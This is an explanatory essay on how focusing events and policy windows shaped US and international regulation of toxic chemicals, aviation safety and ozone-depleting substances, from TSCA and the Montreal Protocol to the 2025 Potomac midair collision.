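Chemicals that cause harm slowly seldom produce a focusing event as Birkland defines it. Morone and Woodhouse point out that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Laws on toxic substances have mostly reached the policy agenda in other ways.

The American law on toxic substances began in 1971, when the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, published a report on the subject and the Nixon administration sent Congress a bill. Existing laws covered air, water, food and drugs, but no agency could assess a chemical's overall effects before it spread. The House and Senate each passed versions of the bill in the next two years but could not agree on how much control the government should have over a chemical before it went on sale.

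Several scandals then came close together. In 1974 a plastics company disclosed that workers exposed to vinyl chloride had died of a rare liver cancer. In 1975 doctors found that Kepone, a pesticide, had poisoned workers at a small plant in Hopewell, Virginia, and the state soon closed the James River to fishing. Tests also found high levels of PCBs, oily liquids that electrical manufacturers used as insulation, in Hudson River fish. Scientists had also begun to warn about damage to the ozone layer. Together these events probably opened the policy window, though no single one broke the deadlock. President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act on October 11, 1976.

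News coverage had a clear effect on only one part of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the ban on PCBs, which were the only chemicals Congress singled out for a ban. Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before starting to produce a new chemical, but they did not have to run any safety tests, and most notices included no health data. If EPA did not act within the 90 days, the company could begin production. The 1938 drug law had a similar 60-day wait, but it required drug companies to supply evidence of safety.

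The Toxic Substances Control Act let roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there. EPA could order a company to test one of them only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it, and then completing a full rulemaking. In the Act's first three decades, the agency required tests on only about 200 of these chemicals.

### Asbestos in court

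Asbestos should have been an easy case. It was already a well-established cause of lung cancer and other fatal diseases when EPA announced in 1979 that it planned to regulate the mineral. The agency spent ten years assembling the evidence, and in July 1989 it ordered a phase-out of almost all remaining uses.

In October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act allowed EPA to use only the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The judges held that EPA had to weigh the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels, before it could justify a ban, and that it had not done so. They also thought some of the bans cost far too much for the few deaths they would prevent. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would cause more than twice as many deaths as EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe,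 shingles and roof coatings.

The court left in place the ban on new uses of asbestos. It was much easier to stop products that nobody yet made than to remove those with factories, customers and no ready substitute. The technical window for the old uses had closed decades before EPA tried to act. The agency did not attempt another ban on an existing chemical under the same section for about 25 years.

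The law was weak, but chemicals may not have done great damage in the meantime. Morone and Woodhouse argued in 1988 that the United States had avoided catastrophe from toxic chemicals. They cited careful estimates that workplace and consumer chemicals and air and water pollution together caused 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths. They acknowledged that some harm might not have appeared yet, and nobody could say how much because EPA had required so few tests.

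### The 2016 reform

Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey introduced his first bill to replace the 1976 system in 2005, and kept introducing new versions with almost no Republican support. In May 2013, weeks before he died, he agreed on a compromise with Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. By then, industry had become more interested in a federal law. States were passing their own bans, retailers were dropping suspect ingredients, and European law was already making companies produce safety data.

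In January 2014, after Lautenberg and Vitter had reached their compromise, a tank in West Virginia leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River, and some 300,000 people lost their tap water for days. Officials had very little toxicity data for deciding when the water was safe, because the chemical was one of those that the 1976 Act had let stay on the market without tests. The leak clearly illustrated the problem that reformers wanted to fix, yet Congress took another two and a half years to pass a new law. The leak probably strengthened the reformers' case, but the compromise explains the law's passage much better.

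The House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016. EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, and may order tests without a full rulemaking. It must ignore cost when judging whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and the "least burdensome" test is gone. A new chemical cannot go on sale until EPA has made a finding about its safety. In exchange, industry won limits on what states can do while EPA is studying a chemical and after it has acted.

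EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, in March 2024. J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026) lists a second rule, for other fibres and for asbestos already in place. Elsewhere the programme has slowed. Bloomberg Law's *Fewer Chemical Bans Foreseen in EPA's Coming Risk Control Rules* (2026) reported in June that several rules were late and would probably ban fewer uses than earlier ones. Borst's *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (2026) reported that the agency postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals in July. EPA's power to charge companies fees under the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. At midyear, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, committees in both houses had drafted bills to renew it but had not introduced them. Like the risk management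 plans, the duty to evaluate chemicals is written into law, but EPA's speed and strictness still depend on money and on who runs the agency.

### REACH

The European Union had the same problem with old chemicals. From 1981, companies had to test new substances before selling them, but about 100,000 substances already on the market were exempt, and these made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. This also favoured old chemicals over possibly safer replacements, since only the replacements needed tests. National authorities could study the old ones, but by 2001 they had completed only a few assessments.

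The EU reformed its chemicals law without an accident to prompt it. Environment ministers asked for a review in 1998, the Commission published its plan in 2001 and a formal proposal in 2003, and the EU adopted the regulation, known as REACH, on December 18, 2006. Chemical companies, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, and the American government pressed for a less strict version, and they won reduced data requirements for substances made in small quantities.

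REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) makes companies responsible for providing safety data. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety information, and the amount of information required rises with the tonnage. Companies may not sell a substance they have not registered. The rule covers both new and existing substances, and the deadlines for existing ones ran from 2010 for the largest volumes to 2018 for the smallest. For the most worrying substances, companies may need permission for each use.

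Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, far more than any regulator could have assessed on its own, but many of the files are poor. German government scientists checked the files for high-volume chemicals and reported in 2018 that about a third did not meet the legal requirements. The companies could keep selling the chemicals while the European Chemicals Agency asked them for the missing data.

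## Aviation: from the 1956 Grand Canyon collision to the 2025 Washington collision

In the early 1920s, the United States had no national rules about who could fly a plane or what condition it had to be in, and aviation companies were asking for federal control. American chemical companies, by contrast, mostly accepted it late and under pressure. No single crash produced the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the law that aviation companies got.

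### Why the industry wanted regulation

The first airlines struggled to win customers. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by the archivist Charles Downs, lists the obstacles they faced as public scepticism, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and a lack of airports and marked routes. Federal licences would help passengers and insurers distinguish sound companies from stunt pilots flying war-surplus biplanes. The government might also pay for beacons along the routes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* (Lee, 1984) points out that this was hyperbole, probably meant to liven up a congressman's speech, but agrees that aviation's supporters did want federal rules.

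Several bills still failed because manufacturers distrusted one another, defenders of states' rights disliked federal licensing, and Hoover annoyed influential congressmen by mishandling a draft. In 1925 Congress turned airmail over to private contractors, which attracted big investors. That September a Navy airship, the Shenandoah, crashed in a storm. General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect, and his allies in Congress wanted a single department for all aviation, civil and military. President Coolidge thought this extravagant and asked an old friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry.

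Morrow's board reported in just over a month and recommended a small bureau in the Commerce Department. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. The crash of the Navy airship Shenandoah helped the Act pass when it did, but it had no bearing on civil pilots' licences, which reformers had been proposing for years.

The Act told the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, mark out airways and investigate accidents. Congress avoided a fight with the states by limiting licensing to interstate and international flying, but it required everyone on the airways to obey the traffic rules. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former flying instructor who had written much of the House bill, became the first regulator. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records that he issued the first regulations on the last day of 1926. The Act was not purely proactive, since civil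 aircraft had already killed people, but it came before many Americans had bought an airline ticket.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the 1958 Act

On June 30, 1956, two airliners that had left Los Angeles minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside the marked airways, where controllers did not keep aircraft apart and pilots had to watch for one another. A controller in Salt Lake City had position reports showing both planes at 21,000 feet and due to cross the same line at the same minute, but he had no duty to warn either crew.

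The government knew before the Grand Canyon collision that its air traffic system was out of date. In 1955 the Budget Bureau set up a study group under William Harding, and at the end of that year the group called for a long-term national plan. In February 1956, more than four months before the collision, President Eisenhower chose Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to write one. Airlines had also begun ordering jets, so officials knew roughly when faster traffic would arrive.

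After the collision, Congress gave the air traffic system more money for radar and controllers. In May 1957, Curtis recommended an independent agency to manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft, and a temporary board to develop new equipment until the agency existed. Congress created the board that August in the Airways Modernization Act but gave it no power to direct traffic, and the armed forces and civil authorities still ran separate systems in the same airspace.

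Two more collisions in 1958 exposed that division. On April 21 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On May 20 a military jet trainer hit a Capital Airlines plane over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill for an independent agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 1958.

The 1958 Act's main achievement was to put civil and military air traffic under one authority. That idea came from Curtis's plan, and the two collisions with military jets made it urgent. Popular histories usually credit the Grand Canyon collision with the Act, but that collision involved two civil airliners. It was clearly a focusing event, and it probably sped up the Budget Bureau's release of money for radar. The Act's passage after repeated collisions fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in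 which policy windows open after repeated experience of the same failure. Even without the crashes, the arrival of jet airliners would probably have forced some reform within a few years.

The Act remains the foundation of American aviation law. In 1967 the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the new Department of Transportation. Accident investigation went to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but cannot order them.

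### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

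People inside Boeing and the FAA knew much of this beforehand. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would react within about four seconds. The company later gave MCAS much more power over the tail and persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency told pilots how to respond to the failure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

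Critics had also warned about how the FAA certified aircraft. It had long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and government auditors had questioned its supervision of them for years. In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged the agency to delegate more of this work.

The FAA could order the software fix without a new law. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after most other countries had done so. In November 2020 it ordered changes that made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often the system could act. Congress dealt with certification in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a large spending bill, 21 months after the second crash.

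Under the Act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical systems. Managers who improperly pressure those employees face penalties. The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt formal safety management, a requirement the agency finalised in 2024.

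Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, partly because the agency had far too few engineers to do it all. It also continued to let manufacturers certify a new model as an amendment to an old one. Boeing had done this with the MAX, using a certificate from the 1960s, so the plane did not have to meet some modern standards. The only provision of the Act that would have forced an expensive redesign barred approval of new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When the deadline arrived, two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the fleet.

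### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a charted route down the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by the board's chairwoman). The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's limit.

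The controller had let the helicopter's crew take responsibility for avoiding the jet by eye. The crew said they could see it, but the board concluded that they did not know a collision was coming. The airliner's collision-warning system announced traffic, but its designers had prevented it from issuing escape instructions below 900 feet to avoid too many false alarms near airports.

Since 2020, aircraft in busy airspace have had to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. No rule required ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The National Transportation Safety Board has recommended the technology since 2008, according to California Insider. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require traffic displays for air tours in crowded areas, and it repeated the request in October 2023. In November 2024,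 about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more.

Investigators simulated what better equipment would have told the two crews:

| Seconds before the collision | Warning | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Airliner with ADS-B In: traffic ahead, low, three miles, descending | No such equipment on board |
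| 48 | Tablet in the helicopter: alert about the airliner | The pilots had tablets but were probably not watching them, and could not have heard an alert over the noise |
| 35 | Airliner with ADS-B In: traffic ahead, low, two miles | No such equipment on board |
| 19 | Airliner's existing system: "Traffic, traffic" | The crew received it, with no direction or distance |
| 1 | None | The airliner's crew reacted |

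ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports Homendy's statement that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision. The board's written finding that the airliner's crew "could have" acted earlier is more cautious and seems better worded. The pilots were busy with a difficult turn, and city lights hid the helicopter until about ten seconds before impact. Forty more seconds of warning would still have given them a much better chance. The equipment would have compensated for a badly placed route, which the NTSB listed first in its statement of probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review the route or act on earlier recommendations.

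The Senate responded with the ROTOR Act, a bill to require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting its position, and passed it unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon withdrew its support the day before the House vote, citing budgetary burdens and unspecified security risks, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). On February 24, 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The chairmen of the House transport and armed services committees had both spoken against the bill.

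Those chairmen had their own broader bill, the ALERT Act, which addressed all 50 of the safety board's recommendations. DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026) notes that early drafts lacked a firm ADS-B In requirement. The version the House passed on April 14, by 396 votes to 10, had the same 2031 deadline as the Senate's bill. The two chambers then negotiated for months, mostly over military aircraft.

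Lawmakers announced a deal on December 7. It would require ADS-B In on aircraft that already have to broadcast their position, and end the military exemption for routine and training flights but not for special missions. The FAA would also have to review helicopter routes nationwide, Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (IANS, 2026) reported on December 8 that some operators could get up to two more years to install built-in equipment, and that Congress had not yet passed the agreement. Its sponsors expected to attach it to a year-end package, as Congress had done with the 2020 certification law.

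Neither bill was law 22 months after the collision. Congress had enacted one narrow measure, in the annual defence act of December 2025. It required military helicopters training near Washington to be detectable by airliners' collision-warning systems, but allowed the military to waive the requirement. The Black Hawk in the collision already met this standard, since it set off the airliner's traffic warning. The most important changes by December 2026 came from the FAA, which had closed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route, restricted the use of some runways and temporarily reduced the number of arrivals.

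### Learning from near misses

Aviation also finds dangers by collecting reports of near-crashes. This practice, too, began with a disaster. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received a warning.

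The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then warns the FAA and the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports.

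In 1997 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, partly in response to a White House commission that was set up after the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 and had called for a steep cut in fatal accidents. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. Its members sorted past crashes by type, such as flying into high ground or losing control, and estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove and what it would cost. They then adopted the best ones, often voluntarily, without waiting for a new regulation.

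By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83 percent. The programme was not the only cause, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft and the FAA was requiring better terrain warnings. Fatal airline crashes had also become so rare that one more or one fewer could change the figure noticeably. But the improvement lasted, and after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, no American airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025.

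From 2007 the team could also draw on pooled flight recordings and pilots' reports from many airlines, which let it look for hazards that had not yet killed anyone. Near misses can substitute for accidents as evidence because they often have the same causes, are far more common, and leave the crews alive to explain them. Airlines have good reason to cooperate because one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers too. An airline or the FAA can adopt a new procedure or a clearer chart without help from Congress or a policy window. One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision alarms.

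Safety data did not prevent the fatal 2025 collision over the Potomac. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided there in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing that section of the helicopter route. They raised it again in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why nothing was done. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its specification reserved the term for hazards on the ground. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when a helicopter on this route or the one leading into it came within 500 feet of an airliner. The FAA had the data but had never used it to count such encounters, and the Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme.

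Part of the failure was organisational, since the controllers who understood the danger could not change the route. Disruption to traffic also mattered, more than expense. Keeping helicopters and airliners properly apart would have meant holding helicopters and sending some airliners around for another landing attempt, at an airport already short of room. A 2023 request to reduce arrivals also failed, and a manager told investigators that it was considered "too political".

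Expensive equipment is also harder to require because the FAA has to weigh the cost of a major rule against its expected benefits. Those benefits are largely deaths avoided, which the agency estimates from past accidents, so even hundreds of near misses do not raise the estimate until there is a crash. Research on cockpit collision warnings began in the 1950s, after the Grand Canyon disaster, and the FAA settled on a design in 1981. Congress did not order airlines to install it until December 1987, sixteen months after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people.

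## The ozone layer, 1974–1990

In 1978 the EPA banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because of a prediction that these gases would thin the ozone layer, although nobody had yet measured any thinning. The FAA, by contrast, estimates the benefits of a new safety rule largely from past accidents. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut production of CFCs. Popular accounts credit the treaty to the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, but the chief American negotiator gave the hole a much smaller role.

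### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Small amounts of it in the stratosphere, mostly 9 to 22 miles up, absorb much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and eye damage and reduce harvests. CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, poison people or react with most other substances, so refrigerator makers adopted them in the 1930s to replace dangerous gases such as ammonia. Aerosol makers began using them around the Second World War.

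Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so winds eventually carry them up to the stratosphere, which can take ten years. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, and each one starts a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom, leaving ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The most common CFCs last for roughly 50 to 100 years, so chlorine goes on reaching the ozone layer for decades after production stops, and a government that waited for visible damage could not quickly reverse it.

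### A ban based on a prediction

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published this theory in *Nature* in June 1974. Congress already knew about threats to ozone. In 1971 another chemist had calculated that exhaust from 500 supersonic airliners could destroy up to half of the ozone layer. Congress stopped the American supersonic project that year, though cost and sonic booms were also major objections. Congress held a hearing on CFCs before the end of 1974.

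Researchers could not test the theory by measuring ozone alone. Morone and Woodhouse explain that levels can vary by up to 25 percent from day to day, and that most scientists thought human-caused depletion would not be detectable until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. Early ground measurements showed natural variation and no clear sign of depletion, according to CIRES's *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026). Scientists therefore tested the theory one step at a time. Weather balloon measurements showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere in the predicted amounts and disappeared higher up at the predicted rate. In laboratories, ultraviolet light split chlorine atoms from CFC molecules. The industry accepted these first steps within about a year.

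The industry, which had $400 million to $450 million a year in American sales at stake, still disputed whether the ozone loss would be large enough to matter. The American Chemical Society protested that a ban would be "the first regulation to be based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". But in 1975 a federal task force assumed CFC sprays would be banned and recommended banning the gases in new refrigerators and air conditioners too, unless new evidence contradicted the theory.

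Congress settled the argument over proof in the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, which let the EPA ban the sprays if it could "reasonably" expect CFCs to endanger health or welfare. A National Research Council report recommended waiting for further study, but the EPA proactively banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

Spray cans were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Pumps and other propellants were cheap, many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays, and American manufacturers had started to abandon them before the ban. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effects of both the chemists' 1974 warning and call for a boycott and the 1987 treaty.

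### The stall and the Vienna Convention

CFC refrigerants were harder to regulate. The EPA considered banning them but backed away, partly because manufacturers said there was no economic substitute. In 1980 it proposed instead to limit the growth of total American CFC production, and received about two thousand formal complaints. The Reagan administration, which took office the next January, let the proposal lapse.

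The science also began to seem less alarming. In 1979 the National Research Council forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy more than 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its forecast to 2 to 4 percent. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes. Makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics kept increasing their use of CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world output was back to about its 1974 level. This pattern resembles Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle.

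Environmental lawyers kept CFCs on the EPA's agenda. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and in January 1986 the EPA published a plan with a deadline for deciding whether to do so. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the EPA to produce the plan long before the science was certain.

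International talks had begun in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, though its factories were producing far below capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention, signed on March 22, 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The delegates also asked the UN to resume work on a protocol with binding controls and aim for signature in 1987.

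### The ozone hole

Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. A Japanese researcher had also recorded unusually low levels. NASA's satellite data soon confirmed the loss and showed that it covered an area about the size of the United States.

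No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The theory of 1974 implied a small loss over many decades, mostly at much higher altitudes. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, but others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. An American expedition in 1986 found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine, but this did not end the dispute.

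On September 16, 1987, the day delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, a NASA research aircraft flying from southern Chile recorded ozone falling sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced its first results two weeks later, and in March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. The polar vortex, a ring of winter winds around Antarctica, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and chlorine interacts with the cloud particles in ways that allow it to destroy ozone rapidly once sunlight returns in spring (NOAA, 2026).

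The delegates signed with some questions answered and others open:

| Question | State of the evidence on September 16, 1987 |
|---|---|
| Do CFCs reach the stratosphere and release chlorine? | Yes, from measurements in the mid-1970s |
| Does chlorine destroy ozone? | Yes, in theory and in the laboratory |
| Would continued growth in CFCs deplete ozone worldwide? | Models agreed that it would, but not on how much |
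| Had ozone already declined worldwide? | Unclear, because the satellite instrument that suggested a decline was deteriorating |
| Did CFCs cause the Antarctic hole? | Disputed until March 1988 |

### Did the hole cause the protocol?

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the negotiators as "spurred on" by the discovery of the hole. The diplomatic history site ADST makes the same connection and attributes the hole to man-made chemicals, a link nobody proved until six months after the signing.

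Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, gave a different account to a Senate committee. He said that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, and that the models showed no global ozone loss for at least another 20 years (Benedick 2005). Negotiators had a practical reason to set the hole aside, since a treaty based on it would have lost its justification if the hole had turned out to have a natural cause. They argued instead over global forecasts, which did not include the hole.

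The hole could still have influenced people who never mentioned it in the talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that it made precaution acceptable even though the negotiators had officially excluded the hole from the talks. It kept ozone in the news and showed that the atmosphere could change abruptly in a way no model had predicted, which undermined the industry's argument that governments could safely wait for better measurements. The timing also fits. In early 1985 the United States wanted a ban on spray cans, and by late 1986 it wanted to cut CFC production by about 95 percent.

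But by late 1986, CFC output was also rising again, a large international scientific assessment had appeared, and the EPA faced its own deadline. In a draft study that year, the agency estimated that unrestricted growth in CFCs would cause more than 150 million extra skin cancers among Americans alive then or born by 2075. That September, the main American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits.

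Governments had set the 1987 target date for a protocol before the discovery of the ozone hole appeared in print, and the two sides' proposals were older still. Some kind of protocol would therefore probably have followed even without the hole. It might well have been only a freeze, though, because the European Community wanted little more than that when it entered the final round of talks in late 1986.

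The ozone hole fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event reasonably well, but its full political effect came almost three years after its discovery, once scientists had explained it. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The Senate approved the protocol on March 14 without a dissenting vote, and the scientific panel reported the next day. The panel blamed CFCs for the hole and found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

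### Few producers, substitutes and trade rules

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, and CFCs provided only about 2 percent of its revenue. American producers expected the lawsuit to bring new domestic rules and preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to help persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). As a result, the American delegation arrived with considerable support from industry as well as Congress.

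Substitutes for CFCs were less ready than the usual account implies, because they existed for spray cans but not for refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them, and the Montreal Protocol then gave them that reason. In January 1988 AT&T announced that a solvent derived partly from citrus fruit could replace CFCs in cleaning many circuit boards, a use that manufacturers had considered especially hard to change.

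The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Further rules covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A company could not escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty, because it would lose most of its customers. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so that a few governments would not bind themselves while large producers stayed out. It took effect on January 1, 1989.

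### A treaty built to be tightened

The protocol first required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then to cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. It also required them to freeze consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these limits by ten years.

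The Montreal Protocol required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Members could then tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound every member without a new ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which governments had to ratify. The Foreign Service Journal calls this ability to adapt to new information perhaps the protocol's greatest strength. The United States, by comparison, took 40 years to replace its weak 1976 law on toxic substances.

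The members used these powers almost immediately. The first review, in 1989, found that chlorine in the stratosphere would keep rising even if every country made the original cuts. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. They also created a fund, initially worth $160 million over three years, to pay for developing countries' conversion to other chemicals. China and India had stayed out of the 1987 treaty, partly because it offered them no such money, and both joined within about two years.

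| Meeting | CFC cuts in industrialised countries, from 1986 levels | Main chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | Five CFCs and three halons |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | Ten more CFCs and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already at 100% | HFCs, substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

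In 1987 the delegates could not have agreed on a complete phase-out, and some of the evidence for one did not yet exist. They could agree to halve production and meet again. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) calls the Montreal Protocol an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before the science is certain. This describes the first cuts well, but the complete phase-out of 1990 was largely reactive, because scientists had by then measured the damage and identified its cause.

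### Recovery

Every country has ratified the protocol, and the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The scientific panel's latest full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if governments kept current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. The 2026 assessment's executive summary is out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full report is due at the end of the year.

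Year-to-year changes in the ozone hole are a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

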